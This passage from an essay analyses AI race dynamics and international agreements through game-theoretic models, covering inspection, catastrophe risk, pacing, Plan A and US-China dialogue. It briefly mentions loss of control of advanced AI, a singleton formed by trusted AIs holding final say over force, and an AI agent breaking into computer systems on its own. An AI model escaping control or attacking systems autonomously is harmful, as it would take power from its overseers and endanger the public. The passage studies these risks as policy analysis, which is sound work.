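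Their analysis concerns nuclear programmes, so it doesn't settle who would benefit more under an AI agreement. In Gan's model, if AI halves the cost of monitoring, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9. But if AI also makes some programmes impossible to detect, cheaper monitoring can't make up for it once the prize is large enough.

The habit of improving inspection only after a failure would be particularly dangerous here. Inspectors could learn from Iraq because its secret programme had not made it dominant. If the first AI breakout they missed were decisive, they would have no chance to apply the lesson.

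### When inspection itself is a threat

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the transparency needed to assure others of compliance can threaten a state's security, because opening military sites to inspectors also shows a rival what to attack.

The American "Open Skies" proposal of 1955 would have let the United States and the Soviet Union freely photograph each other's territory from the air. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of Krass's book, explains why the Soviet Union refused. The United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate information about where they were, which the flights would have supplied. American leaders did fear a surprise attack, though, and the flights could also have reassured them.

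The dispute had begun in 1946, when the United States proposed establishing international control of atomic energy before it gave up its bombs. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons first and arranging inspection afterwards. The Americans thought a promise to disarm meant little without inspection, while the Soviet government regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage. Krass thinks both sides were largely sincere, but he gives examples of governments demanding inspections they expected the other side to reject. A government that says an agreement is impossible to verify may therefore simply not want the agreement.

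In the running example, inspection can reduce one state's temptation to cheat while increasing the other's. Suppose A's inspections lower B's chance of a successful breakout from 40% to 15%. If A also learns enough about B's data centres and defences to raise its own chance from 15% to 30%, the agreement still fails, because A is now above the 22% threshold.

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, so this danger would add to it. At the start of the pause, cooperation is worth 1.64 after subtracting the monitoring cost, compared with 1 for an open race. Each country could therefore accept a loss of security worth up to 0.64. By month 18 the limit is 0.04, and even a slight worry about what the inspectors might learn would make a country prefer the race.

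## How a shared risk of catastrophe supports restraint

Inspection restrains a state by making a breakout more likely to fail. The risk of losing control of the AI it builds can also restrain a state, because even an undetected breakout could ruin both the state and its rival.

Suppose a breakout has a chance p of ending in catastrophe for both sides, after which each receives X a year. Otherwise it brings dominance with probability q, as before. A very patient state keeps the agreement if

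C ≥ (1 − p)[qW + (1 − q)N] + pX,

so the critical probability becomes

q* = [(C − pX)/(1 − p) − N]/(W − N).

In the running example, the effect depends mainly on how bad the catastrophe is.

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | q* if catastrophe is worth 0 a year | q* if catastrophe is worth −20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 0.33 | no chance of success is high enough |

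These invented figures are for a case in which the rival holds back, so a state can avoid the catastrophe by holding back too. If the rival is already racing, restraint protects a state much less. A shared danger can therefore give both sides a reason to keep an agreement without giving either a reason to stop racing first.

### When a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) began the formal study of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Teams in their model can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. A disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy, which limits how much the fear of disaster can restrain the teams. Later models allow a disaster to be worse than losing to such an enemy.

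Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, consider two countries that can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by giving up precautions. One of them is certain to get it first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost for the added risk. A country gains by accelerating alone if

(extra chance of being first) × (value of being first − value of being second) > cost of the added risk.

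Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The expected gain from this higher chance is 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2.

| A country's expected payoff | Added risk costs 1 | Added risk costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Only the other accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

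With a loss of 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a loss of 3, each does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this kind of coordination problem a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and a race are then both stable. In this model the race stays stable however large the loss, because a country whose rival accelerates bears the loss even if it holds back.

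*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, asks how dangerous superintelligence has to be for restraint to become stable. If neither side builds it, both get 0. A side that builds it alone gains W with probability 1 − p and suffers a harm K with probability p. It does better to hold back if pK ≥ (1 − p)W, or

p ≥ W/(W + K).

If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the risk has to be at least 50% to support restraint. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect these thresholds, since nobody loses if both hold back.

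The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments. He points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, whereas in the safety advocates' view, building superintelligence is the same as using it. If one side built it in secret and kept control, the other could no longer retaliate. He concludes that mutual restraint needs a risk of catastrophe "well north of 50%". That figure is right only if catastrophe is about as bad as victory is good.

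Ash's point about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because each side still has to trust the other. If the risk of catastrophe is only just high enough to make restraint stable, a state must be almost certain that its rival is also holding back. Suppose defeat is as bad as victory is good, and catastrophe is nine times as bad as defeat. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state would hold back only if it were certain that its rival was doing the same. At 12%, it could tolerate a 19% chance that its rival was racing, and at 20%, a 56% chance.

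Repeating the game can make restraint easier to sustain. In another version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and once either accelerates, both do so in every later round. A cheater therefore has an advantage for only one round before the other country responds. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round and acceleration brings no other benefit in the meantime, the cheater's expected gain falls from 2 to 0.2, and any cost above 0.2 is enough to sustain restraint. If the other country needed five rounds to notice, the cost would have to exceed about 0.8.

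Restraint probably looks too easy in this model, where accelerating changes who gets AGI first but not how soon it arrives. If accelerating also made AGI arrive sooner, a cheater would be more likely to win before anyone responded.

### How far two firms would push a dangerous technology

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine how far two firms with such preferences would race.

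Each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops, and once stopped it can't start again. Its profits grow with its own technology and shrink as its rival's improves. The risk of disaster comes from pushing the more advanced technology further, so the risk disappears once both firms have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

If each firm can immediately see the other stop, the race has an upper limit, where the growth in profit from a firm's own progress equals the risk of disaster. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and, with nobody left to race against, will prefer to stop as well, so neither goes further.

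The limit can still be very dangerous. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers it at 25%. The risk of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. The firms stop after about 2.3 years, with a 53% chance of disaster by then. If they could commit to the date that was best for both, they would stop after about seven months, with a 12% chance of disaster. These numbers are only illustrative, but competition can add this much danger even when both firms are rational and can see each other perfectly.

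Slow monitoring can remove the limit. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on, and the risk continues until the rival finds out. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a continuing race ends in disaster after one period on average. Endless racing is then an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive. The threshold is this high because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing to the end, so even a small chance that the rival notices in time can make it worthwhile to stop first. Endless racing is only the worst equilibrium, and there are still others in which both firms stop.

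### Why faster monitoring can weaken restraint

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. Two rational firms can still end the race by stopping together at a known date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears the news.

If each firm can learn sooner that its rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But a known stopping date becomes harder to keep. Each firm is tempted to continue past the date until it has proof that the other has stopped, and it loses little by waiting when that proof comes quickly.

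In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Moderately fast monitoring is then worse than either slow or very fast monitoring. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, both firms can stop at a known date. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes less than about 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again.

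This happens only when trust is very low. In the example, the chance that the rival is willing to stop has to be between roughly 7% and 12%. Above 12%, at least one of the two ways of stopping works at any speed of monitoring. The result is a good reason not to assume that every improvement in inspection helps, but it isn't a general argument for inspecting less.

All of this assumes that the danger ends when the firms stop. If existing systems remain dangerous, a firm that stops still faces the risk they pose, and only the additional risk from further progress gives it a reason to stop. Suppose firms discount the future at 5% a year and each further year of progress permanently raises the yearly risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If that risk is already 5%, a firm whose progress raises its profit by 8% a year will stop. If it is already 20%, the same firm will continue, because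 it has less expected future profit to lose. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

### Slowing down until safety catches up

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Safety advances at a fixed speed, slower than the fastest possible development. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays within the level that safety has reached. If it goes past that level, the risk continues until safety catches up, even during a pause.

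Suppose that a firm developing at full speed adds 40 percentage points to its own yearly profit growth and takes 20 from its rival's, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Profits then grow 20% a year if both firms race and 10% if both keep pace with safety, so racing together adds 10 percentage points of growth. If the yearly risk of catastrophe beyond the safe level is below 10%, the firms prefer to race and can't sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety.

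Between 10% and 20%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing, and they can sustain it by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing only falls behind. Above 20%, racing regardless of what the other does is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

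Hidden progress weakens pacing in the middle range. If firms keep new models secret until they release them, one can race unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps after its rival responds. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 25% a year, pacing survives a detection delay of up to about eight months if the yearly risk is 11%, 17 months if it is 12%, and four years if it is 15%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that third-party evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay.

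Fudenberg and Koh model firms in both papers, but suggest that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In their models, a firm that falls behind can still race, so the threat of racing supports pacing even after a rival has made progress in secret. If a secret lead of eight months were decisive, the threat would come too late. The models therefore show how danger can restrain ordinary competitors, but they leave out the possibility that one side wins permanently, which is the main reason to doubt that danger would restrain rivals seeking dominance.

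### Two states and a winner

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a race that one state can win. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and causes a catastrophe, while a state that pauses creates no such risk.

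Whether each state pauses or races depends on the size of the frontrunner's lead, how much of the benefit goes only to the winner, how far chance rather than the lead decides who wins, and the harm from a catastrophe, K, measured against a safe victory worth 1. Roussel and colleagues find four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

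The table applies their formulas to a case in which the winner takes everything and the lead counts for a lot.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both act alike | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | K below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 60% | below 2.1 | 2.1 to 6.9 | never | above 6.9 |
| 75% | below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | never | above 3.9 |
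| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

Roussel and colleagues conclude that racing is most likely when the states are nearly level, because that is when cutting corners most affects who wins. If an evenly matched state races while its rival pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. A frontrunner with a 90% chance raises it only to 98% by racing, so it has much less reason to take the risk.

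This is right about how long a race can last. A mutual race between equals is stable until K reaches 8.9, but when one side is a 90% favourite, it is stable only until K reaches 1.0. However, equals can also agree to pause at a lower K, 1.6. With a 90% favourite, the laggard won't pause until K reaches 3.7, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Equality therefore makes an agreement easier to keep once both sides trust each other, but it also makes a race harder to escape if they don't.

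The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In the 2023 survey that Aarne and Petrie also used, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents to an older survey put the combined chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. These surveys measured different things, and none measured the added risk from a race between two states. If that risk were 5%, equally matched states would need a K of at least 2.9 for a mutual pause, compared with 1.6 at 15%. The 2.9 figure also assumes that a safer race gives a state less extra speed.

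A more basic problem is that pausing, as the formulas define it, resembles a careful race more than a moratorium. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them safely develops superintelligence. This is why one state's restraint can reduce the danger even while the other races, which it can't do in Abraham and colleagues' model. If pausing meant stopping development, a state that paused alone would probably leave its rival to win, and the risk would hardly change. Safe Harmony would then be much harder to reach than the table suggests.

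### Rivals that disagree about the danger

The analysis so far has assumed that both sides agree on how dangerous a race is. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions as a limitation of their model, and Roussel and colleagues leave it to future work to study differing beliefs about the harm.

When rivals disagree about the risk of catastrophe, whether an agreement holds depends on the more optimistic one. Suppose both think catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory is good, but the United States puts the risk at 20% and China at 5%. The United States would hold back if it could be sure that China would too. But China would expect to gain half the value of a victory by racing alone (0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5). A state that dismisses the risk behaves much like Fudenberg and Koh's firm that never stops, and even the suspicion that a rival thinks this way can keep a race going.

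Leaders may also agree about the risk but value the outcomes differently. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that building superintelligence quickly might let an individual decision-maker live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader would see a long pause as a loss, so he would accept a higher risk of catastrophe before choosing to wait.

One reply is that opinions are converging. Roussel and colleagues point to a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and the network of government AI safety institutes that followed. The declaration and the institutes are good evidence that governments have heard the warnings, but only weak evidence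 that they would make real sacrifices in response, since signing a declaration doesn't require a government to give up a lead. Roussel and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The two sides may not need to agree fully about the danger to reach an agreement, though. The more worried side can offer better terms, or both can support inspections that make racing less likely to succeed. In the example, China would need a very large offer, worth at least half a victory, but at an estimated risk of 9% it would need only about a tenth of a victory.

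### A leader that spends its lead on safety

As Aarne and Petrie noted, a state far ahead might use part of its lead to make its AI safer. In the running example, suppose the leader has an 80% chance of dominance if it avoids catastrophe, and catastrophe is worth −20 a year. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a breakout is worth about 2.6 a year, less than the 3 the leader gets from cooperation, so it prefers to cooperate. If using half its lead on safety cut the risk to 5% but lowered its chance of dominance to 50%, a breakout would be worth about 4.2, and the risk of catastrophe would no longer be enough to restrain it.

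This objection works only if the extra time reduces the risk. Six months might be enough to fix known faults but not to solve a problem that nobody understands. The leader would also have to judge correctly when its system had become safe, while a rival was catching up and perhaps threatening to attack.

A lead can also encourage restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the 90% favourite will pause at a much lower K than an evenly matched state whose rival is racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a leader close to the safe level may pause and let its rival catch up, after which both keep pace with safety. But if safety is far behind, the leader races on, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and facing the existing risk for too long. Whether a lead encourages caution depends on how much the leader can improve safety in the time it has, and on what it expects to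 happen when that time runs out.

### When progress in alignment makes racing more tempting

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. If it succeeds, a breakout becomes less likely to end in catastrophe and therefore more attractive. Suppose a breakout that avoids catastrophe has an even chance of bringing dominance, and catastrophe is again worth −20 a year. Patient states then keep the agreement as long as a breakout's risk of catastrophe is above about 10%. If alignment research cut that risk from 15% to 8%, the agreement would fail, and the states would go from avoiding the danger to running an 8% chance of catastrophe. The danger they face is greatest when the risk is just low enough for the agreement to fail.

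Roussel and colleagues' formulas give a similar result. If alignment research cut the risk of catastrophe from racing from 15% to 5% without reducing the speed a state gains by racing, a mutual pause between equals would require K to be at least 6.8, up from 1.6.

This is a serious objection to relying on fear alone, but a poor argument against alignment research. If the risk fell to 1%, the states might race, but they would be much less likely to destroy themselves than if they raced at 15%. Restraint based on a high risk is also fragile, since one mistaken or overconfident government can end it.

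Research can also strengthen restraint if it makes safety advance faster. In the example of the two firms, suppose safety advances at three quarters of development's top speed instead of half. The boundaries between Fudenberg and Koh's three regions then fall from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%, because the firms give up less growth by keeping pace with safety. At a yearly risk of 12%, racing regardless of the rival would no longer be an equilibrium. If research instead cut the yearly risk from 12% to 8% without making safety advance faster, racing would be the only one of the two outcomes that could last. Faster safety progress still doesn't guarantee restraint, since racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as development.

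The effect of safer AI on states depends on whether they can share its benefits without racing. At the 8% risk that broke the agreement, a breakout was worth about 3.5 a year and cooperation only 3. If the agreement let both states use AI once it was safe, and this raised the value of cooperation to 4, they would keep it. A permanent ban would not allow this, so each advance in alignment would make the ban harder to maintain.

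## Agreements designed so that no single defection is decisive

States can negotiate terms that make a breakout less tempting. In the running example, very patient rivals cooperate as long as q, the chance that cheating brings permanent dominance, is no higher than 0.22. Better terms can lower q, raise the value of cooperating (C), or reduce what a cheater gets from success (W) or failure (N). The calculations below again use invented numbers except where a source is cited.

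### Disarming in small steps

Suppose A and B agree to close all their large AI training centres. If they agree to close them all at once, A could secretly keep its own open and might have a 40% chance of achieving dominance before B could reopen. If they instead close a quarter at a time, and each checks the other's closures before continuing, cheating in any one round might offer only a 10% chance. Very patient rivals would break the first agreement and keep the second.

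Small steps lower q only if the checks work. If A could cheat in all four rounds without B noticing, it would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. A state that plans to cheat may also behave well at first and wait for the round where it would gain the most from cheating.

If rivals disarm in equal steps, each step is riskier than the last, because the same number of hidden weapons matters more when each side is allowed fewer. The steps therefore have to get smaller as the arsenals shrink, or stop while both sides can still defend themselves.

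Irreversible steps carry an extra risk. If B has demolished its training centres rather than sealed them, it can't reopen them when A stops complying, and A keeps whatever advantage it has gained. B should take an irreversible step only if it could accept the result even if A took no further steps.

AI development may also be hard to divide into small steps. In a preliminary draft of *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) point out that one more warship matters little to a navy that already has a hundred, whereas a nuclear weapons programme has little value until it produces a working weapon. They expect the race to transformative AI to be more like the nuclear case. If a single breakthrough takes a country most of the way to dominance, no schedule can divide that breakthrough into smaller, safer steps.

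### Keeping the means to respond

An agreement can let each side keep some capacity to restart its programme. Suppose A has a 35% chance of a successful breakout if B has nothing in reserve. If a stock of unused chips lets B recover in time in half of all cases, A's chance of success, q, falls to 17.5%, which is low enough for the agreement to hold.

But A would have a reserve too, and could use it to cheat. If cheating this way gave A a 50% chance of success before B responded, q would be 25% even with B's reserve, and the agreement would fail. Reserves are therefore safest if neither side can use its own without the other noticing. B also has to be able to use its reserve quickly, since in Gan's example a two-month delay in restarting shortens the longest pause that can hold by eight months.

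### Paying a rival to hold back

A country that leads in AI might also pay a laggard to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager explain why neither a lump sum nor instalments are likely to work. A laggard can take a lump sum and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to race effectively. The laggard expects this, so it refuses the deal.

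They propose that the leader share knowledge instead. The laggard gives up one kind of research and receives other discoveries that the leader has already tested. Because the laggard keeps learning, it could still return to the race if the leader broke its promise. The arrangement also raises C, since the two countries don't both spend money on the same discoveries. In extensions of the model, such bargains are possible even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

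Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. They note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They think civilian help was an important reason countries such as Egypt and Ukraine gave up the option, though they acknowledge that alliances also contributed and that some critics blame the help for spreading weapons technology. The precedent may not apply to a laggard as powerful as China, which has more reason than most countries to refuse permanent second place.

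Whether the bargain works depends on how far one country trails the other in AI. If minor advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind may agree not to compete. If minor advances are valuable and the stakes of coming first are high, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal.

Sharing knowledge also changes each side's chance of a successful breakout. Suppose the leader has a 30% chance and the laggard 5%. If sharing changed these to 20% and 15%, both would be below the 22% limit. If it instead raised the laggard's chance to 25%, the laggard would have a reason to cheat rather than the leader.

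The laggard could instead make concessions to the leader. A leader with a 30% chance of dominance needs at least 1 + 9 × 0.30 = 3.7 a year to stay in the agreement, and a laggard with a 5% chance needs at least 1.45. Cooperation produces 6 a year, which is more than the 5.15 they need together. If the laggard gives up 1 a year, the leader gets 4 and the laggard 2, so both prefer the agreement. With such transfers, very patient rivals can cooperate as long as their chances of dominance add up to no more than 44%, even if one is above 22%.

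The concessions must not make the leader stronger in the race. Trade terms or support in a territorial dispute would be safer than chips or engineers. The concessions would also have to continue for as long as the leader was tempted to cheat, because a leader that had already received everything could resume racing.

### One project instead of two

Rivals that developed AI together would have no separate leads to fear. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a forum post, proposes a shared programme under multilateral oversight that each country can verify. It argues that AI brings similar economic gains whether countries develop it together or alone, but that developing it alone carries far greater risks of war and loss of control. If so, C would be much closer to W than in the running example.

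But either partner could try to seize the shared project, and the post does not settle who would control the finished system. Suppose the project's data centres are in A, and A has a 30% chance of expelling B's staff and finishing the work alone. A would then be as tempted to seize the project as to run a secret programme of its own, and B would have helped pay for the project. The partners could reduce that chance by dividing the system between sites so that neither could run it without the other. They could also each take a copy of every new system, but then either could keep developing its copy in secret.

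Rivals could also agree not to build the most dangerous systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose banning research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. They believe this would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. Such a ban would lower q without raising C much.

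### An authority above both rivals

A joint project or a ban would be easier to maintain if an international authority could stop any country that broke the rules. To do this reliably, the authority would have to be able to overpower its strongest member. It would then have something close to a decisive strategic advantage itself, and could become a singleton.

An authority of this kind would therefore solve the problem of cheating by ending the rivalry, but countries would still compete to control it. If A had a better than 22% chance of capturing the authority and ruling the world through it, A would have a reason to try. The founders could make capture difficult by dividing command among several countries or limiting the authority's forces. But if Bostrom is right that a singleton could be perpetually stable, a mistake might be impossible to correct.

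A weaker authority would be less dangerous. An agency that could switch off data centres but had no army would be unlikely to conquer anyone. But a powerful country might be able to ignore it, so the other members would still need some way to retaliate.

### Plan A

The most detailed current proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026 as a scenario running from 2027 to 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that the authors recommend the plan but don't predict that it will happen. Five of them put its chances between 3% and 15%.

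| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their computing power and pause all new training. |
| 2030 | Research restarts under rules meant to slow progress, make research public, spread AI widely and keep progress reversible. |
| 2034 | Each side can bring about the destruction of the computing power that the other has built since the deal. |
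| 2035 | AI matches the best human experts in every field, and countries stop making it more capable. |
| 2040 | Countries cautiously resume progress towards superintelligence. |

Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips declare their holdings first. Within a year, inspectors account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 such chips. Each government also installs devices in the other's data centres to check that nobody is training new models. By the end of 2029, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

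These terms are meant to keep q low. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, argued in a podcast recorded in July 2026 (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that a secret programme with so little computing power could not keep up with the public ones. If it could reach superintelligence in two years, he said, the much larger public projects could probably do so in a few months. This speed advantage helps only if the other countries discover the secret programme in time and are willing to race it.

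Publishing research makes it harder for any declared project to build a secret lead, but it also helps covert ones. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another of the plan's authors, estimates that covert projects could use 38% of all progress in AI if research were fully public, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. The author still prefers openness, partly because outside experts could then help regulators recognise dangerous research.

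The plan also tries to stop one country from outgrowing the other. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, notes in *Introducing Plan A* that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would increase about ninefold in ten years. The countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to zones that they all monitor, and they cap it at one doubling a year. Because AI continues to improve and every participating country gets access to it, C should be much higher than under a permanent ban.

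*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the public projects under the deal, or is about to, at around 20%. This looks just low enough for the running example, but it includes the chance that nobody tries. If a serious attempt were 50% likely, it would need a 40% chance of success to produce a 20% risk. But q could be lower, because a covert project could overtake the public ones without achieving permanent dominance.

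The same author reports a colleague's estimate that a slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years, equivalent to nearly 7% a year. Expecting an agreement to fail eventually can help to break it sooner. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a 7% yearly chance of returning to a race lowers the highest q at which the agreement holds from about 0.20 to about 0.10.

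### Destroying each other's computers

A collapse of the agreement would be especially dangerous after several years of building data centres. Kokotajlo suggests that countries one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033 because they would have more computing power. Plan A is meant to return both sides roughly to where they started.

It offers two ways to do this. New chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its chips at those sites before its rival could seize them. Both countries would then fall back on an agreed reserve that reflected the balance of power before the deal. This is meant to lower q by slowing any renewed race, and to lower N by making a cheater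 lose its investment.

The weakness is that the victim would lose its new computers too. The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, raised this objection with Kokotajlo and credited the underlying point to Davidson. A cheater might bet that the victim would rather accept the violation than ruin its own economy.

Suppose A openly begins a breakout. If B does nothing, it keeps its 3 a year unless A succeeds, in which case it gets nothing. If B destroys A's computers, A destroys B's in return and both receive 1 a year. B prefers to do nothing if

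3(1 − q) > 1,

which holds whenever A's chance of success is below two thirds. A could then attempt a breakout without risking its share of cooperation. If B had a response that cost it only 0.5 a year, it would respond to any chance above about 17%.

Kokotajlo wants the destruction to be expensive so that countries don't threaten it in ordinary trade disputes. He accepts that a country might call its rivals' bluff, but thinks this would happen only if the rivals considered the danger fairly small. That isn't very reassuring, because a country could advance in stages that were each too small to provoke a response. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related criticism that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements before the two sides start destroying data centres. The chip codes might help. If a country could switch off a small part of its rival's computing power, it could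 answer a minor violation without wrecking both economies.

Until 2040, the plan has each country supervise its own companies instead of relying on a single global regulator. Then, Alexander explains, the countries give the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons to AIs that they are sure they can trust. Human leaders continue to make ordinary policy. If those AIs acted together, they would probably form a singleton, because no government could overrule them on the use of force.

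This would solve the enforcement problem only if the AIs were as trustworthy as everyone believed. AI will also be a weak enforcer when the deal has to start, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, although the review predicts that AI will become much better at enforcing agreements later.

### Pressing a rival towards defence

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Eric Drexler suggests redirecting the arms race toward defense. He thinks advanced AI could design and build enough defensive weapons to protect every major power, and develop ways to verify that they were only defensive. Arms manufacturers could use much of the same technology and expertise, so their earlier investments would not be wasted.

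If one side recognises this possibility before the other, Drexler proposes that it press its rival to accept an arrangement that would benefit both, relying mainly on warnings, which he distinguishes from threats, following Schelling. A state that makes a threat promises a punishment it might not want to carry out, while a state that gives a warning describes what will follow from the situation anyway, such as the danger of an uncontrolled arms race. Warnings may be more credible and less provocative.

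In Drexler's example, each state receives 95 if both seek security through defence. If only one seeks domination, it receives 100 and the other receives −100. If both seek domination, each receives an uncertain payoff between −100 and 100. Drexler believes that well-informed states with confidence in each other would cooperate. But with these payoffs, a state certain to win would still gain 5 by defecting.

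Cooperation becomes much easier if defences make victory uncertain. If a failed attempt led to an even gamble between 100 and −100, N would be 0 and the critical probability would be 95/100, or 95%. The figure is this high because dominance, at 100, is worth hardly more than cooperation, at 95. Drexler notes that his numbers cover material welfare and may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory. If dominance were worth 200 and N were still 0, the critical probability would be about 48%.

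Whether AI would favour defence is uncertain. Drexler argues that advanced AI in the right position can "thwart anything", but an attacker would also have advanced AI. The transition could also be dangerous, because if A finished its defences first, it could attack B with less fear of retaliation. The two sides would therefore have to build their defences in step.

Drexler also says that a state which understands that mutual security is feasible but rejects it would signal possible hostile intent. Such a state would be hard to distinguish from one that doubted the new defences would work. Treating an honest sceptic as an enemy could start the kind of spiral that Schelling described.

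### What the United States and China have agreed

So far, the two governments have announced much less than any of these proposals would require. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official statements, in which they planned the next exchange for November or earlier.

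In a speech reported on 11 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue was in place and that the countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. None of these measures limits how far either country may develop AI or gives inspectors access to its data centres, so they do little to change q directly.

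The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests that countries might use it when an AI agent breaks into computer systems on its own. A government that knew such an attack was an accident would be less likely to mistake it for the start of a breakout. But a country could call a deliberate attack an accident, so its rival would need evidence. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to share.

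Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Stafford and Trager's model, a small gap can sometimes give the leader more reason to bargain, because the laggard could still win.

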